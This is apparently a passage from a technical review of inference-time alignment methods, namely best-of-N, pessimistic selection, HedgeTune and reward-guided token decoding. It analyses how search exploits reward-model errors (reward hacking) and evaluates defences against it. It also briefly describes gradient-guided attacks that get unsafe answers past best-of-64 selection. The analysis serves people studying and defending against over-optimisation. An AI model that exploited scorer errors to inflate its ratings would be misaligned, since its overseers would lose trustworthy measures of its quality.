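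Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$, the pessimistic method's performance never falls below a guaranteed level once $N$ is large enough, however many more candidates it draws. With the right $\beta$, that level matches the best possible rate. The right $\beta$ depends on coverage and the reward model's error, which developers may not know, so they have to tune $\beta$.

The experiments used school maths problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. True quality was judged by whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 candidates. "BoN" is best-of-N and "Pess." is the pessimistic method.

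| Reward model | GSM8K, BoN | GSM8K, Pess. | MMLU, BoN | MMLU, Pess. | MATH, BoN | MATH, Pess. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Best-of-N was less accurate than no search only with the smallest reward model. With Llama-RM, it matched the pessimistic method even at 8,192 candidates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences aren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they report results for its best $\beta$ but don't tune $N$ for best-of-N. Choosing a better reward model mattered much more than choosing between these two selection rules.

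### Stopping at the peak

Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-N but try to stop at the right point, which they call the hacking threshold. They describe four ways in which true quality can respond to stronger selection: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The third pattern is reward hacking, which occurs when quality improves with the score among low-scoring answers but declines among the highest-scoring ones. Hacking is inevitable only under that condition, despite the title of their theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

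The theorem's claim that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality is also too broad. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The average quality of best-of-N is then 0.40 with one candidate, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The claim does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. That assumption is plausible, but a developer should check it.

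Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both the reward model's scores and true ratings, which could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every answer. It converts the scores to percentiles $u$ and finds the number of candidates $n$ at which true quality $r_t(u)$ stops rising:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

In the nonsense example, the solution is about 31. But the calibration sample has to include the errors that search would exploit. A sample of 500 answers would contain no nonsense 61 per cent of the time, and HedgeTune would then not identify a stopping point.

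HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-N. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, so a smaller $\lambda$ gives high scores less influence. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-rated. If rewards are evenly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average reward.

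In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and made the scorer wrong only for the highest-scoring answers, whose true quality fell as their scores rose. Even when this affected just the top 5 per cent of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when there were about 50 or more candidates. This shows that the method works when the error has exactly the form it is designed to handle.

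Khalaf and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using the gold-model design. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a larger reward model, and in some runs they deliberately made 25 per cent of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs true reward rose and then fell, and tuning any of the three methods avoided the fall. In others the scores conflicted with true reward from the start, so the best setting was no steering at all. In this test they searched for good settings directly, and people didn't judge the answers.

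### From best-of-N to tokens

The KL formula, the bounds on shortfall and both sets of experiments apply to choosing among complete answers sampled independently from the base model. A token-level decoder selects at every step, and each choice changes the candidates at the next. The argument about overrated winners still applies, because the decoder picks the highest-scoring candidate, but the formulas don't predict how quickly the damage grows.

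Exploitation of scorer errors may grow faster in token-level search than in best-of-N, because a 128-token answer involves 128 selections and the scorer has to rate unfinished text. Token-level search can also reach much rarer texts. If an answer requires ten particular choices, each with a probability of 0.2, the base model writes it about once in 10 million attempts. Best-of-N would need millions of samples to find it, while a decoder's shortlist of ten tokens would probably include the right option each time. The same process can lead the decoder to a rare answer that the scorer overrates.

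Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence of reward hacking in their paper on Stackelberg Reward Shaping (SRS), their method of changing rewards before steering. They ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B with different weights on the reward and had GPT-4 compare 300 answers with the unsteered model's. They saw no reward hacking at a weight of 0.5. At higher weights the average reward rose, but ARGS lost to the unsteered model in more than 60 per cent of comparisons. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS's own reward fell at high weights, whereas here it rose, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

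### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is to give the scorer a low weight. A weight of 0.5 worked for ARGS, but a low weight reduces the benefit where the scorer is right. Capping the reward limits only the extreme ratings. When Wang and colleagues capped the reward for each token at 2, hacking disappeared even at higher weights, while a cap of 5 helped less.

SRS builds on this cap. "Stackelberg" refers to a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. Here, the designer of the reward moves first and the decoder responds. The best threshold for each prompt equals the average original reward that the steered model will earn. SRS estimates this average from 10 candidates and replaces the sudden jump in reward with a smooth curve. Across six combinations of dataset, model and decoder, GPT-4 rated SRS as good as or better than the same decoder with unchanged rewards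 in 59 to 75 per cent of comparisons. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that reward hacking doesn't explain the gains. But these comparisons include only steered decoders, so they don't show that people would prefer SRS to no steering.

In another experiment, adding random noise to the reward during decoding barely changed SRS's results. This suggests that SRS tolerates random errors, but search does more damage by exploiting systematic ones, such as when a reward model consistently overrates flattery.

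A KL penalty protects fluency, but it is less effective against rare, badly overrated answers. Huang and colleagues point out that the KL-regularised solution can fall short of the best possible rate however strong the penalty is. Khalaf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that RLHF can lead to reward hacking despite its KL penalty when very large scoring errors are common enough.

Using several scorers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two scorers each overrate one answer in 1,000, as in the nonsense example, and the decoder uses the lower of their two ratings. If their errors are independent, both overrate only one answer in a million, and the best number of candidates rises from about 31 to about 1,000. If they share half of their errors, it rises only to about 44. Reward models trained on similar data probably share many errors. Khalaf and colleagues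 list combining reward models among the defences tried "to varying success", and according to the title of one paper they cite, it mitigates reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

A separate judge can reveal over-optimisation, as GPT-4 did in the ARGS test, but it doesn't prevent it. Safety limits also need a separate judge, because a guarantee like InferenceGuard's covers only the cost model's score.

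Results can depend heavily on which judge the researchers choose. Wang and colleagues had three public reward models rank 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40 per cent of pairs and ranked the same answer first for only 20 per cent of prompts, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. When Skywork-Qwen guided ARGS and UltraRM judged the results, SRS improved the average rating only from −4.58 to −4.52. With Skywork-Llama as the guide and Skywork-Qwen as the judge, SRS raised it from 3.20 to 3.40. A gain that holds under a different judge is better evidence than a larger gain measured only by the reward model that guided the search. The judge also has to be kept out of tuning, because developers who try many settings and keep the one it rates highest are selecting for its errors too.

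### Good answers the base model never proposes

A perfect scorer would remove over-optimisation, but it couldn't select an answer that isn't among the candidates. If the base model writes a good answer once in 100 attempts, best-of-64 includes one 47 per cent of the time. If it does so once in a million, even 8,192 samples include one less than 1 per cent of the time. Token-level search can assemble a rare answer token by token, but it fails if a necessary token is missing from the short list considered at each step.

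This limit matters most when an attack has changed what the base model is likely to write. The attacks in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* did this, and about a third of them still succeeded against best-of-64. An attack can succeed because the scorer passed over a safe answer or because none of the candidates was safe. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but checking whether any of the 64 answers was safe would.

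Using the reward model's gradient to propose new text can get around the limit, but it removes some of the base model's protection against bad text. SEA, a decoder that uses this gradient to adjust the logits directly, often produced incoherent answers in the same tests. It scored 7.34 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 8.03 for ordinary decoding. GGRO's text stayed more fluent, probably because it changes so few tokens.
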